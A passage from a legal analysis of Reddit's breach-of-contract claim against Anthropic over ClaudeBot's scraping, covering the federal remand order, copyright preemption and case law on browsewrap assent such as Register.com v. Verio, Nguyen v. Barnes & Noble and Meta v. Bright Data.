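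Rijo reports that in finding Anthropic bound, Judge Thompson cited the more than 100,000 visits that Reddit attributes to Anthropic's bots. These visits fit Reddit's theory that a visitor accepts the user agreement with each visit, but no number of visits would form a contract if nobody at Anthropic knew or should have known of the terms.

Neither Loeb & Loeb nor Crowell & Moring mentions any discussion of notice or assent in its account of the contract ruling. If Judge Thompson had held that a crawler can accept terms behind a link it never displays, that would have been the most novel part of her order, and law firms that advise websites and AI companies would hardly have left it out. It seems safe to conclude that she did not analyze notice and assent as a California court would have to before enforcing the agreement.

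Judge Thompson could have remanded the case without finding that Anthropic was bound by Reddit's user agreement. If a San Francisco jury eventually decides that Anthropic never agreed to the terms, Reddit's claim would fail under California contract law, and the remand would still have been correct. Lawyers call a statement dictum if the judge could have left it out without changing the result. Dictum may persuade a later court but does not bind it.

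Reddit can still use the order. On a demurrer, the California motion Anthropic has since filed, a judge also assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. A federal judge read the same allegations, heard both sides and evidently thought the allegations described a contract. Reddit can fairly present that as a considered view of its complaint. Its lawyers can also quote the exchange about bots and scraping to stop Anthropic from arguing later that the terms allow what its crawlers did.

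That exchange helps Reddit show breach more than it helps show that a contract was formed. A lawyer who explains in court what a document forbids has not admitted that the client agreed to it. What Anthropic's lawyers knew about the user agreement in March 2026 is also not evidence of what its engineers knew in 2024. For any visits after June 2025, Reddit could point to its complaint as evidence that Anthropic knew the terms, because Anthropic had the complaint by then and it described them.

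The comparison with a demurrer is also limited, because a judge ruling on one accepts the facts alleged in a complaint but not necessarily the plaintiff's legal conclusions. Reddit's allegation that Anthropic's bots requested pages is factual, but its claim that Anthropic thereby "accepted" the user agreement is largely a legal conclusion. A state judge would have to decide whether the alleged facts support it.

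Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about what the sentence means. Judge Thompson took Reddit's contract as pleaded and used it to classify the claim. Crowell & Moring went further, advising clients that her findings signal that user agreements "can serve as independent grounds for liability". That fairly describes what a website may plead. But the order does not decide that anyone is liable, and it does not help a website with a badly displayed link to its terms when a defendant disputes notice.

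### Appeal, and the state court's freedom to disagree

Anthropic could not ask a higher court to correct the sentence in the order. Under section 1447(d) of title 28 of the United States Code, an order remanding a case to the state court it came from "is not reviewable on appeal or otherwise". The exceptions, for certain civil rights cases and cases involving federal officers, do not apply here. The Supreme Court has held that the bar covers a remand for lack of jurisdiction even if the judge got the law wrong. Congress wanted to keep parties from spending years litigating which court should hear their case.

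Because the order could not be appealed, Reddit is also limited in how it can use it. Under a doctrine called issue preclusion, a court will sometimes refuse to let a party reargue an issue that another court has decided. The doctrine generally applies only if the parties actually litigated the issue, the first court had to decide it, and the losing party could have appealed. The question of whether Anthropic agreed to the terms meets none of these conditions.

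Preemption is a closer question, because both sides argued it fully and the judge had to rule on it. But the Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust* (2006), where investment funds feared that a federal judge's reasons for a remand would bind the state court on the federal defence they planned to raise next. The Court said that because the funds could not appeal those reasons, the state court was free to reject them.

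A state judge would have grounds to reconsider preemption. Judge Thompson had to resolve doubts in favour of remand, a rule that doesn't apply when a court decides whether a defence succeeds. She also did not have to rule on conflict preemption, which bars enforcement of a state right when it would undermine the purposes of the Copyright Act. Anthropic had cited *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) in its notice of removal. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) reports that another federal judge in San Francisco decided in that case that X, formerly Twitter, was trying to set up a "private copyright system". Reddit answered that conflict preemption is only a defence and can never move a case to federal court. That was enough for remand, but Anthropic can still make the argument in state court.

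A California trial judge must also follow the published decisions of the state's appeal courts, but not those of federal trial judges. One of those state decisions, *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), is less favorable to contract claims than the cases that helped Reddit on remand. The court there declined to treat a promise as an extra element just because it was a promise, and looked at what was promised. In their motion, Reddit's lawyers distinguished *Kabehie* with an argument from *Craigslist v. 3Taps*. They wrote that the contract in *Kabehie* was a "bare substitute for copyright protection", whereas Craigslist's terms governed access to its website and the permitted uses of it. Reddit's ban on overloading its servers fits that distinction well, but its ban on commercial exploitation of its content is harder to separate from copyright, since copyright owners also charge for commercial use.

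Anthropic and Reddit continued to dispute preemption after the remand. On 12 August 2026, less than five months after the order, their lawyers argued the issue for nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

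## Register.com v. Verio: repeated automated visits as acceptance

If Reddit's contract claim survives preemption, Reddit will still have to show that Anthropic accepted the user agreement. Reddit does not rely on anyone at Anthropic having clicked "I agree", so it needs a rule under which fetching web pages can count as acceptance. The best-known authority for such a rule is *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld an injunction against Verio. Verio's program collected data every day from the database of its competitor, Register.com. Each response included terms of use, and the judges thought Verio had probably accepted them.

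### What Verio's program did each day

Register.com sold domain names, the addresses under which websites appear. Its contract with ICANN, the non-profit that manages the domain name system, required it to publish its customers' names and contact details in WHOIS, a database anyone could query for free. Verio built and hosted websites. People who have just registered a domain name often need a website, so Verio wanted to reach them within days. Register.com also wanted to sell them these services.

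In late 1999 Verio developed a program to find people who had just registered domain names, as part of a marketing effort called Project Henhouse. Each day the program downloaded the full list of .com, .net and .org names and compared it with the previous day's list to find the new ones. It then looked up which company had registered each new name and queried that company's WHOIS database for the customer's details. Verio's sales staff contacted these customers by email, post and telephone.

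Register.com attached a notice to the results of every query. Under its terms, anyone who submitted a query agreed not to use the data for mass advertising by email. In April 2000 Register.com extended the ban to post and telephone. The notice appeared only with the results, so first-time users saw the terms only after submitting the query that supposedly showed their agreement.

Register.com's lawyers complained in May 2000 and then asked Verio to sign a letter promising to stop all three kinds of marketing. Verio stopped the emails but refused to sign, and it kept telephoning people into July. Register.com sued in August and in December won a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the court decides the case. On appeal, Verio conceded that it had known the terms and known it was violating them, which Anthropic has not conceded in Reddit's case.

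### The apple stand

Verio argued that it never had notice in time because Register.com always showed its terms after sending the data. Judge Pierre Leval answered with a comparison to a roadside fruit stand. A visitor bites into an apple and then sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents. The visitor may well owe nothing for that apple. But someone who returns for more apples several times a day cannot keep claiming to have seen the sign too late.

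Leval accepted that Verio's argument "might well be persuasive" if its queries had been "sporadic and infrequent". The number of queries mattered because each one brought Verio another copy of the terms. He contrasted the case with *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), in which his court had refused to enforce terms against people who downloaded a program once. They would have had to scroll down the page to see the terms, and there was no evidence that any of them had.

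Verio also argued that it had known the terms but never agreed to them. It cited *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, a 2000 ruling in which a federal judge in California doubted that posted terms bound a regular user who was not required to tick an "I agree" box. Leval thought the box unnecessary. If someone offers a benefit on stated conditions and another person takes it knowing those conditions, he wrote, "the taking constitutes an acceptance of the terms".

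He relied on section 69(1)(a) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Silence is not normally acceptance, so a car dealer cannot sell people a car by writing that they have bought it unless they object. Section 69 makes an exception for a person who takes the benefit of offered services, had a reasonable chance to reject them, and had reason to know that the provider expected compensation. An example is a homeowner who watches a gardener mow the lawn every week, knows the gardener expects to be paid, and says nothing.

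The section Leval cited does not fit Verio's case perfectly. Register.com wanted to limit what Verio did with the answers to its queries, not to be paid for providing them. Leval's rule is broader than the section because it covers any stated condition. Reddit might satisfy even the narrower section for visits after February 2024, since by then Google had agreed to pay for the same content.

Section 1589 of California's Civil Code contains a similar rule, so a judge there would not have to borrow New York's. Under section 1621 (2007 edition), conduct can show both that a contract exists and what its terms are. Federal judges in California had also moved towards Leval's position before he published it. According to the case digest Internet Library, the court hearing *Ticketmaster* refused in March 2003 to dismiss the contract claim, holding that using a site can form a contract if the user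 actually knows that the terms provide for this. Tickets.com, like Verio, had collected its information with a robot.

### Refusing the terms and taking the data anyway

The strongest criticism of the decision is a draft opinion by Judge Fred Parker, the third member of the panel. He was assigned to write an opinion in Register.com's favour but changed his mind while drafting it. He died in August 2003, before the court ruled, and his colleagues published his draft as an appendix to the decision.

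Parker agreed that repeated queries had put Verio on notice of the terms, but he did not think that knowing the terms amounted to accepting them. A person can reject a proposal and go on doing what they were already free to do. Nobody owned the data, and ICANN's contract required Register.com to answer queries and did not allow it to forbid marketing by post or telephone. Verio could therefore treat each notice as another proposal to reject. Parker wrote that Register.com could have withheld its answers until the user agreed, but it provided them first.

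Leval replied that Verio could either take the data on the terms it knew about or not take it. Register.com's promises to ICANN were for ICANN to enforce, and the contract between the two expressly gave outsiders no rights.

This reply works well for apples, which the owner of the stand may refuse to hand over, but less well if the taker is already entitled to the thing. If someone puts up a sign in a public park demanding 50 cents from every walker, the walkers owe nothing, even if they read the sign daily. Reddit is closer to the fruit stand than Register.com was, because no body like ICANN requires it to show its pages to crawlers, and it could put them all behind a login. But it does not own its users' posts, and it sends them to anyone who requests them without first seeking their agreement. Parker's objection is therefore weaker against Reddit's rules on how visitors use its servers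 than against its rules on what they later do with the posts.

Eric Goldman raises a different objection in his blog post *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*. He argues that the Verio decision conflates contract with quasi-contract, under which a court orders someone to pay for a benefit that it would be unjust to keep for free. A person who eats apples every day may owe their value under quasi-contract without having agreed to anything, whereas a contract would also bind that person to any other terms on the sign. Under quasi-contract, Reddit could recover at most the value of what Anthropic took, which is roughly what Reddit seeks in its unjust enrichment claim. Only a contract would oblige Anthropic to follow robots.txt or get written permission.

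The decision is also more tentative than its reputation suggests. Leval and his remaining colleague were reviewing a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that the trial judge could reasonably think Register.com likely to win its contract claim. Leval discounted the 2000 *Ticketmaster* ruling partly because it, too, came at the preliminary injunction stage.

### A California judge follows Verio

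A year later, in *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2005), a federal judge in San Jose applied the decision to a crawler. Cairo ran a search engine for products on sale in local shops, and its crawler copied retailers' advertising circulars from pages that CrossMedia hosted. Nearly all of CrossMedia's pages carried a notice that anyone continuing past the page agreed to the terms of use, with a highlighted link to them. The terms banned robots and required lawsuits to be filed in Chicago.

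CrossMedia's lawyers wrote to Cairo on 1 November 2004, demanding that it stop. Cairo sued in California eleven days later, asking the court to declare that it had broken no law or contract. CrossMedia replied that the case belonged in Chicago, under terms that Cairo said it had never accepted. Cairo submitted evidence that its programs could not read terms of use and did not alert it to any.

Judge James Ware held Cairo to the terms anyway. Cairo admitted knowing of them since the day before the letter, and its crawler had continued to visit. That was enough to bind Cairo, but Ware added that its "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify imputing knowledge to it even before that date. He cited the Verio decision, although Verio had admitted that it knew the terms, so Leval had not needed to infer it.

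Ware's added point comes closest in these cases to Reddit's theory that visits alone are enough, but his order is weak support for it. The order is marked "not for citation", and Ware wrote that he made his findings only to decide whether the case was in the right place. In this respect it resembles Judge Thompson's remand order, though Ware had evidence to consider because the rules on his type of motion let him look beyond the complaint. CrossMedia's notice was also on the page itself, whereas Goldman wrote in a comment on McCarthy's post that he had to search Reddit's home page for "user agreement" to find the link.

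### Whether a program can accept anything

Neither Leval nor Ware spent time on whether software can agree to a contract, a question legislatures had largely dealt with by then. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law with a section on automated transactions, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. California's version of that section, section 1633.14 of the California Civil Code (2023 edition), covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided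 that the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind.

These rules work well for a supermarket whose system orders milk whenever stocks run low. The supplier's system confirms the price, and the supplier sends the milk. The supermarket has to pay even though no employee at either company sees the exchange.

Anthropic therefore cannot escape a contract merely by showing that no employee watched ClaudeBot fetch Reddit's pages. But section 1633.14 allows programs to form contracts without determining whether a particular request forms one, so it would not support an argument by Reddit that nobody at Anthropic needed to know of the terms. The supermarket decided in advance to buy milk and set up its system to place orders, and an order is clearly an acceptance. A crawler's request for a page contains nothing about terms, and its operator may never have intended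 to make a contract.

Other parts of the law support this narrower reading. Section 1633.2 of the California Civil Code (2016 edition) defines an agreement as the parties' bargain "in fact", which a court finds in their words or infers from the circumstances. Under section 1633.5 of the code (2023 edition), the electronic rules apply only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which their conduct can show. An explanation of the model law in the Alaska Legislature's records states that "the substantive rules of contracts remain unaffected", and those rules cover notice.

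### A bot's acts and a company's knowledge

To use the Verio decision, Reddit has to attribute two things to Anthropic: what its bots did and what it knew.

Attributing the bot's actions to Anthropic should be fairly easy. Atkinson compares a bot's operator to a construction worker, who is responsible for whatever the hammer hits. Under section 1633.9 of the California Civil Code, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this "in any manner". Reddit's server logs and Anthropic's records would be the obvious evidence.

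A crawler's visits are easier to attribute to its operator than knowledge of what it collected, because the operator may not have read the pages. Suppose a mapping company sends cars to photograph every street in a city. The company is responsible for where its cars go, so if one stops in a private driveway, the company has stopped there. But the cameras will also have photographed thousands of parking notices, and it would be strange to conclude that the company knows what each one says. A crawler's stored pages are similar, so even if ClaudeBot copied the user agreement itself, Reddit would still need Atkinson's argument that a copy counts as notice.

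Atkinson points out that this argument could affect copyright cases too. Some copyright scholars defend AI training partly by arguing that the software does not take in a text's expression, meaning the way its author put things. On that view, a crawler might pass even a very prominent banner without putting its operator on notice. Atkinson thinks it would be odd to hold a company responsible for the words its bot encounters under contract law but not under copyright law. The two issues are less closely connected than this suggests, because notice concerns what the company knew or should have known, while the copyright argument concerns what the software does with a text. Still, an AI company would want to be careful about how it describes its crawler in each kind of case.

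### Companies that should have known

A court can ask what a company in that line of business should know, rather than what its bot knows. McCarthy cites three decisions from outside California that take roughly this approach. In *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (Indiana, 2017) and *International Council of Shopping Centers v. Info Quarter* (New York, 2019), he writes, judges accepted that a sophisticated business may be liable for breaking a site's terms even without proof of actual notice. In *DHI Group v. Kent* (Texas, 2017), the defendant had its own online agreement, similar to the one it was accused of breaking.

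The reasoning has some appeal, because a company that bans scraping on its own site should expect other sites to do the same, and Reddit could compare its user agreement with the terms Anthropic sets for Claude. But knowing that websites usually have terms is different from knowing what a particular site's terms require. If the general knowledge were enough, almost any browsewrap would bind almost any technology company, no matter how well the site had hidden the link to its terms.

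The earlier history of *CouponCabin* (also known as *CouponCabin LLC v. Does 1 through 10*) also suggests that sophistication was not the only factor. The plaintiff, a coupon website, alleged that the defendants had deliberately bypassed its security measures to keep scraping. In June 2016 the judge let the contract claim continue and left the question of notice for later. Eric Goldman's blog post *Scraping Lawsuit Survives Dismissal Motion* (2016) observes that the judge seemed to think a cease-and-desist letter might have told the defendants about the terms.

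Such a letter was decisive when the same website sued another company, PriceTrace. Proskauer's *CFAA Claim Dismissed in Scraping Suit While Contract Claim Survives* explains that the court did not decide whether the terms were conspicuous. At that stage, it was enough that PriceTrace had allegedly received a letter highlighting them and continued to visit the site. By contrast, a machinery seller lost its contract claim in Illinois in July 2018 after suing a competitor for scraping its sales listings. According to Proskauer's *CFAA and Breach of Contract Claims Dismissed in Website Data Scraping Suit*, the court found that the competitor had no notice of the seller's browsewrap terms, even though it was in the same trade.

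McCarthy wrote in 2025 that no court had applied the sophisticated-business reasoning in California, and that imputing a bot's knowledge to its operator was "without precedent" there. McCarthy's second claim misses Ware's order in *Cairo*, though such a limited order, not meant for citation, would do little to persuade a state judge. McCarthy is right to warn more broadly that if Reddit's allegations are enough to show that Anthropic knew or should have known of the terms, the existing standard for businesses means very little.

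### What Reddit would have to prove

When Reddit sued, Goldman listed the Verio decision and section 69 among the arguments Reddit could try but did not yet appear to be making. He thought some of these arguments would require Reddit to amend its complaint.

Reddit's case most resembles *Verio* in the number of visits. More than 100,000 visits in under a year is neither sporadic nor infrequent, although Reddit would have to prove that Anthropic's bots made them and received pages.

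The two cases differ most in how the terms reached the visitor. Verio received the terms with each answer to its queries, whereas a crawler that fetches a Reddit page receives, at most, a link to them. However many pages the crawler fetches, it doesn't receive the user agreement unless it follows one of those links, so repeated visits alone cannot make up for the difference.

Reddit therefore needs other evidence that Anthropic knew the terms. The best evidence would be a dated letter supporting Reddit's allegation that it warned Anthropic about the agreement, but internal messages about the agreement would also work. Anthropic's July 2024 statement about its block list is less useful because Leval's rule requires knowledge of an offer and its conditions, and an instruction to keep out is not an offer. Similarly, if the sign at the fruit stand had read "Not for sale", a visitor who took an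 apple would have stolen it but would not have agreed to buy it.

Reddit's ban on commercial exploitation fits *Verio* better than its ban on scraping without permission. Verio was allowed to query the database, and broke the terms by what it did with the answers. Similarly, a company can fetch a Reddit page and break the ban on commercial exploitation later by training a model on it, whereas the fetch itself breaks the ban on scraping. But the ban on commercial exploitation is also the term that most resembles copyright, so it is the most at risk of preemption.

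When Anthropic learned of the terms could matter as much as whether it did. By Leval's reasoning, a visitor owes nothing for apples taken before seeing the sign. If the earliest proof of knowledge dates from 2024, the Verio decision would support Reddit's case only for later visits, and by then Anthropic may already have had most of the posts it wanted.

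## Nguyen v. Barnes &amp; Noble: why a footer link usually fails in California

Reddit alleges that it warned Anthropic about the user agreement. If Reddit cannot prove that, it would have to argue that its pages displayed the terms so clearly that a reasonable visitor would have noticed them. The leading case on that argument is the Ninth Circuit's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc.* (2014), about a shopper who never opened the terms of use on a bookseller's website.

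### Two cancelled tablets

In August 2011 Barnes & Noble sold off its remaining TouchPads, a tablet that Hewlett-Packard had discontinued, at a steep discount. Kevin Nguyen ordered two and got an email confirming the purchase. The next day the company cancelled the order because demand had been unexpectedly high. Nguyen said the delay had kept him from buying a TouchPad elsewhere at the sale price, and he sued on behalf of himself and other customers in the same position.

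Barnes & Noble replied that Nguyen had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The arbitration clause was in the site's terms of use, which stated that anyone visiting any area of the site accepted them. The link to the terms was in the bottom left corner of every page, and during checkout it was underlined and green. On some checkout pages a customer could see it without scrolling, and on the others it was so close to the "Proceed with Checkout" button that anyone placing an order would have had it in view.

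The Ninth Circuit still found no contract. It held that if a customer does not actually know of the terms, a conspicuous link on every page is not enough "without more", even when it is close to the buttons the customer must press. The judges thought it unfair to expect shoppers to hunt for links to terms they had no reason to suspect would bind them. A site can fix this by asking customers to acknowledge the terms, or by stating on the page that continued use counts as agreement. The judges cited *Cairo*, the 2005 crawler case, as an example of such a statement.

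### How the test tightened

California's courts did not have to follow *Nguyen*, a federal decision about state contract law, but the California Court of Appeal agreed with it in *Long v. Provide Commerce* (2016). The operator of ProFlowers, an online florist, had put links to its terms at the bottom of its web pages and confirmation emails. According to Judge Baker's separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the state court found the links too inconspicuous to give customers notice. It added that even a prominent link needs a sentence explaining that using the site means agreeing to its terms, because the phrase "terms of use" may mean nothing to many people.

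The added point is arguably dictum, since the hidden links were enough to decide the case. But *Long* is a greater obstacle for Reddit than *Nguyen* is, because its holding binds the San Francisco judge now hearing Reddit's case.

*Berman* concerned websites that offered gift cards and free samples in exchange for contact details, which a marketing company, Fluent, then used for telemarketing. One page asked a visitor, Stephanie Hernandez, to confirm her postcode by pressing a large green button labelled "This is correct, Continue!" Tiny grey text between the postcode and the button stated that she understood and agreed to the terms and conditions. The link to the terms was underlined but was the same grey as the surrounding text.

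The Ninth Circuit called this text "the antithesis of conspicuous". It also held that pressing the button did not show agreement, because nothing on the page explained that it would. Fluent could have fixed this with a few words such as "By clicking the Continue button, you agree". Conspicuous notice and a clear act of agreement make up the inquiry-notice test that the court later applied in *Godun*.

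In *Chabolla*, the gym subscription case, ClassPass lost partly because its button labels did not match its notices. The notice on one screen read "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use", but the only button was labelled "Continue". The notice on the checkout screen read "I agree to the Terms of Use", but the button was labelled "Redeem now". Judge Bybee dissented, pointing out that Katherine Chabolla had passed three notices and pressed a button each time. The Ninth Circuit majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one".

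That answer also weakens Reddit's reliance on 100,000 visits, since a visitor who passes the same obscure link every day learns nothing new.

JustAnswer, the company in the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), connects people with experts who answer their questions. Customers paid between $1 and $5 to ask a question, then found they had been enrolled in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The payment page had changed over time, so the judges examined each version separately. One customer had seen small grey text on a grey background. A later version fixed the colour but left the text too far from the button. The page shown to three other customers had a pre-ticked box beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and a button labelled "Connect now". That page failed because nothing on it explained that pressing "Connect now" meant agreeing. The judges said they might have decided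 differently if the customers had ticked the box themselves.

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the Ninth Circuit opinion and then a concurrence criticising the rule he had just applied. He argued that under ordinary contract law, courts look at what a person's conduct reasonably means and do not require anything close to "magic words". He preferred the Second Circuit's approach, under which a person can accept terms by taking a benefit if they knew or should have known of the terms and understood that the other side would treat taking the benefit as agreement. Reddit would have a stronger case under that approach, but it is not the law in the Ninth Circuit.

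### Rulings of 2026

Trial judges have applied these decisions inconsistently. In April 2026 Judge Orrick, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled for ClassPass in *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, on screens much like the ones that had failed a year earlier. The customer had opened an account in 2019 by pressing "Continue with Facebook" on a page headed "Sign up". The judge thought the heading mattered, since Chabolla had seen nothing so clear. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026) points out that the ruling does not cite *Godun*, and compares this area of law to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. The blog's earlier post, *The Ninth Circuit’s Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, had described the aftermath of the two 2025 decisions as "jurisprudential chaos".

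Website owners did worse in some of the year's other cases. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*, the Ninth Circuit held that design elements on the websites of the loan marketplace LendingTree and a subsidiary prevented "mutual assent" to their terms. In a non-precedential decision on 31 August, the court partly upheld and partly reversed a refusal to send customers of SimpliSafe, a home security company, to arbitration. AI companies have the same trouble with their own customers. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes X's loss in *Skaggs*, a case about the terms for its chatbot Grok, as "embarrassing".

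Most of this uncertainty is about sign-in wraps. The ClassPass and SimpliSafe customers had signed up for something or bought it, and the parties disputed whether a particular screen had explained that doing so meant agreeing to the terms. Under Reddit's theory, visiting the site is enough to accept its terms. The case law on that kind of agreement, called a browsewrap, is much more consistent. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Chabolla* that courts "consistently decline" to enforce browsewraps.

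### Reddit's page under the test

On 6 June 2025, two days after Reddit sued, Goldman looked for the link to Reddit's user agreement on the home page. He reports in his comments on McCarthy's post that he could not find it until he searched for the words. The link was at the bottom of the third column, under a list of popular communities, and he had to scroll down to reach it. There was no button to press and no sentence asking visitors to agree to anything.

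On these facts Reddit has a weaker case than Barnes & Noble had. A shopper had to pass the bookseller's link to complete an order, but a visitor can read Reddit without ever looking at the bottom of the side column, where its link appears. Reddit's pages also lack an explicit notice that continued use means agreement, which the Ninth Circuit called "critical" to any browsewrap agreement. The user agreement contains such a notice, but a visitor has to open the agreement to see it.

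Goldman wrote that a win for Reddit on this allegation would "completely blow up online contract formation law as we currently know it". That is hard to dispute, because companies have lost even with links beside the button a customer pressed. If Reddit's link were enough, almost any link on a page would be, and *Nguyen* and *Long* would rarely apply. McCarthy also thinks the contract claim should fail under California law.

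Mass Law Blog likewise calls contract formation the most vulnerable part of Reddit's theory. It adds that bots often request content directly, without loading the full page layout. A crawler that does this might never receive the side column.

Goldman checked only one page, in one browser, after the visits Reddit complains about. A crawler collecting posts would mostly have requested discussion pages, and Reddit may have laid those out differently in 2024. After *Godun*, a court would want to see the version Reddit was sending at the time of each visit. A banner saying that continued use means agreement would help Reddit considerably, but the passages Goldman quotes from the complaint mention only a "prominently displayed" link.

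### A company that was told to stop

Reddit can fairly reply that Anthropic is nothing like a man buying two cheap tablets. The judges in these cases were protecting consumers who had never seen the terms. In *Nguyen*, the Ninth Circuit referred to courts' reluctance to enforce browsewraps "against individual consumers" and quoted a 2006 survey by the law professor Mark Lemley, which found that courts had been willing to enforce terms of use against corporations but not against individuals. In *Berman*, the Ninth Circuit based its standard on the reasonably prudent internet user, not the expert. A company that builds its own crawlers is an expert, and it seems fair to expect it to know that large websites have terms and to look for them.

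Reddit could add that Anthropic publishes restrictive terms of its own. Barnes & Noble tried a similar argument, pointing out that Nguyen's personal website had terms much like its own. The Ninth Circuit rejected it, seeing no reason why familiarity with other sites' terms should give him notice of Barnes & Noble's. But a court might expect more of a company than of an individual like Nguyen, as some judges outside California have.

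The alleged warning is much better evidence. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the outcome might have differed if Nguyen had actually known of the terms, and that courts have "consistently enforced" browsewraps against people who did. Besides the Verio decision, it cited Southwest Airlines' case against BoardFirst, which had carried on after a cease-and-desist letter notified it of the terms. It also cited the 2003 *Ticketmaster* ruling, where the defendant had received a letter quoting the terms. The Ninth Circuit's test in *Berman* has the same exception and applies only if the website's operator cannot show actual knowledge, so the position of the link hardly matters if Reddit can show that Anthropic knew of the terms.

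Reddit would be wise to produce that proof early. The companies in *Berman* questioned the two plaintiffs under oath and later argued that the testimony showed they knew the terms. But the companies didn't submit the testimony until two months after they obtained it, when they had already lost their motion, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to reconsider.

Proof that Anthropic knew of the terms may not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Chabolla* that a user must agree to the terms, "not merely see them". Under the *Restatement* rule that the court quoted in *Berman*, conduct can show agreement only if the person intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may take it as agreement. It would be hard to show that Anthropic intended any visits caused by a fault in its block list.

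Whether Anthropic meets the other condition depends on what Reddit told it. Reddit's user agreement states that accessing the site means accepting the terms. Anyone who has read that clause has received the explanation missing in *Berman* and *Godun*, and knows that Reddit will treat the next visit as acceptance. A letter quoting the clause would therefore be powerful evidence. A message that only called scraping a violation and asked Anthropic to stop would show that Reddit objected, but it would not explain that another visit would form a contract. Even the approach Judge Nelson prefers in his Ninth Circuit concurrence requires the visitor to understand that visiting would form a contract.

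Anthropic could also argue that Reddit had no reason to infer agreement from the visits. On Reddit's own account, Anthropic refused to sign a licence and said publicly in July 2024 that it was keeping its crawler away, which does not look like accepting terms. Reddit would answer that Anthropic kept taking the pages anyway, and that a court should judge it by what it did. Anthropic probably has the better argument if it knew only that Reddit wanted it gone. But if it had read the acceptance clause and deliberately kept crawling, Reddit probably does, because people cannot usually take a benefit offered on known conditions and then reject the conditions.

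It also matters whether anyone at Anthropic read what Reddit sent. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Thermo Fisher Scientific, a medical supplies company that had emailed arbitration agreements to its workers. Law360's *Unread Arbitration Emails Are Unenforceable, 9th Circ. Rules* reports that the court rejected the argument that the emails were enough even if an employee never read them. Anthropic's lawyers would almost certainly read a letter from Reddit's lawyers. The ruling is more of a problem for Atkinson's theory that a company has notice of any terms page its bot copies. An email is at least addressed to the person it is meant to bind, whereas a crawler may copy a terms page by chance. The comparison is imperfect because courts may protect employees in ways they would not protect a technology company.

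### Other ways to show a contract

Besides the Verio argument, Goldman lists several routes by which Reddit might still tie Anthropic to the user agreement, in his comments on McCarthy's post. They differ a good deal in strength:

- Reddit could argue that Anthropic has publicly admitted that the terms bind it. The July 2024 statement about the block list is no such admission, because it concerned where the crawler went and did not mention the user agreement.
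- Reddit could argue that Anthropic knew of the restrictions in robots.txt and that this somehow turned them into a contract. Goldman's "somehow" is fair, since the file contains instructions to crawlers and offers them nothing in return for a promise. It is better evidence that Anthropic knew Reddit objected.
- Reddit could argue that Anthropic's bots followed the link to the user agreement and accepted it as the company's agents. California law allows programs to form contracts, but following a link only opens the document.
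- Reddit could argue that Anthropic's employees learned of the terms when they opened Reddit accounts. This is the most promising of the four, because signing up is a deliberate act and Reddit should have records of the accounts. Reddit would need to show that its sign-up page met the *Chabolla* standard, or that the employee actually read the terms. It would also need an account that someone had opened or used for Anthropic's work, since an engineer who joined years earlier to talk about gardening did not do so on the company's behalf.

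## Meta v. Bright Data: scraping without logging in

If Reddit shows that Anthropic is bound by the user agreement, it must also show that the agreement covers what ClaudeBot did, which was apparently to collect public pages without an account. Meta lost on that point in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, had accepted the terms of Facebook and Instagram and scraped both sites. But Judge Edward Chen found no breach, because the terms did not cover logged-off scraping, which means collecting pages that anyone can see without an account.

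### An advertiser that also scraped

Bright Data offered a dataset of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. The company also kept Facebook and Instagram accounts to advertise its services. Meta had once been a Bright Data customer, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (McCarthy, 2024).

On 29 November 2022 Meta quoted its terms in an email to Bright Data and gave the company 48 hours to stop scraping and selling user data. Bright Data's chief executive replied on 4 December that the company had closed its accounts, was no longer a "user" and rejected Meta's terms. Bright Data kept scraping, and Meta sued in January 2023.

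Both companies asked for summary judgment on the contract claim, which a judge can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Judge Chen therefore had a record from discovery, which Judge Thompson did not. Bright Data conceded that the terms had bound it while it had accounts, so the argument was about what the contract covered. The judge added that Bright Data's letter could not cancel a contract retroactively.

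### What it means to "use" Facebook

Facebook's terms applied to "your use of Facebook" and Meta's other products, and banned collecting data by "automated means" without permission. Meta argued that every visitor uses Facebook, because every visit sends a request to its servers.

Judge Chen read "use" more narrowly, as something account holders do while logged in. Visitors without an account could not see the terms until they started to sign up. Many of the terms made sense only for account holders, such as the rules on real names and passwords and the promise of a personalised experience paid for by advertising. On its help pages, Meta told people they had to create an account "in order to use Facebook".

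The most telling evidence was a clause Meta had removed. In 2009 the terms had applied to anyone "accessing or using" the website, registered or not. The judge inferred that Meta knew how to write terms that covered logged-off visitors and had chosen to stop doing so.

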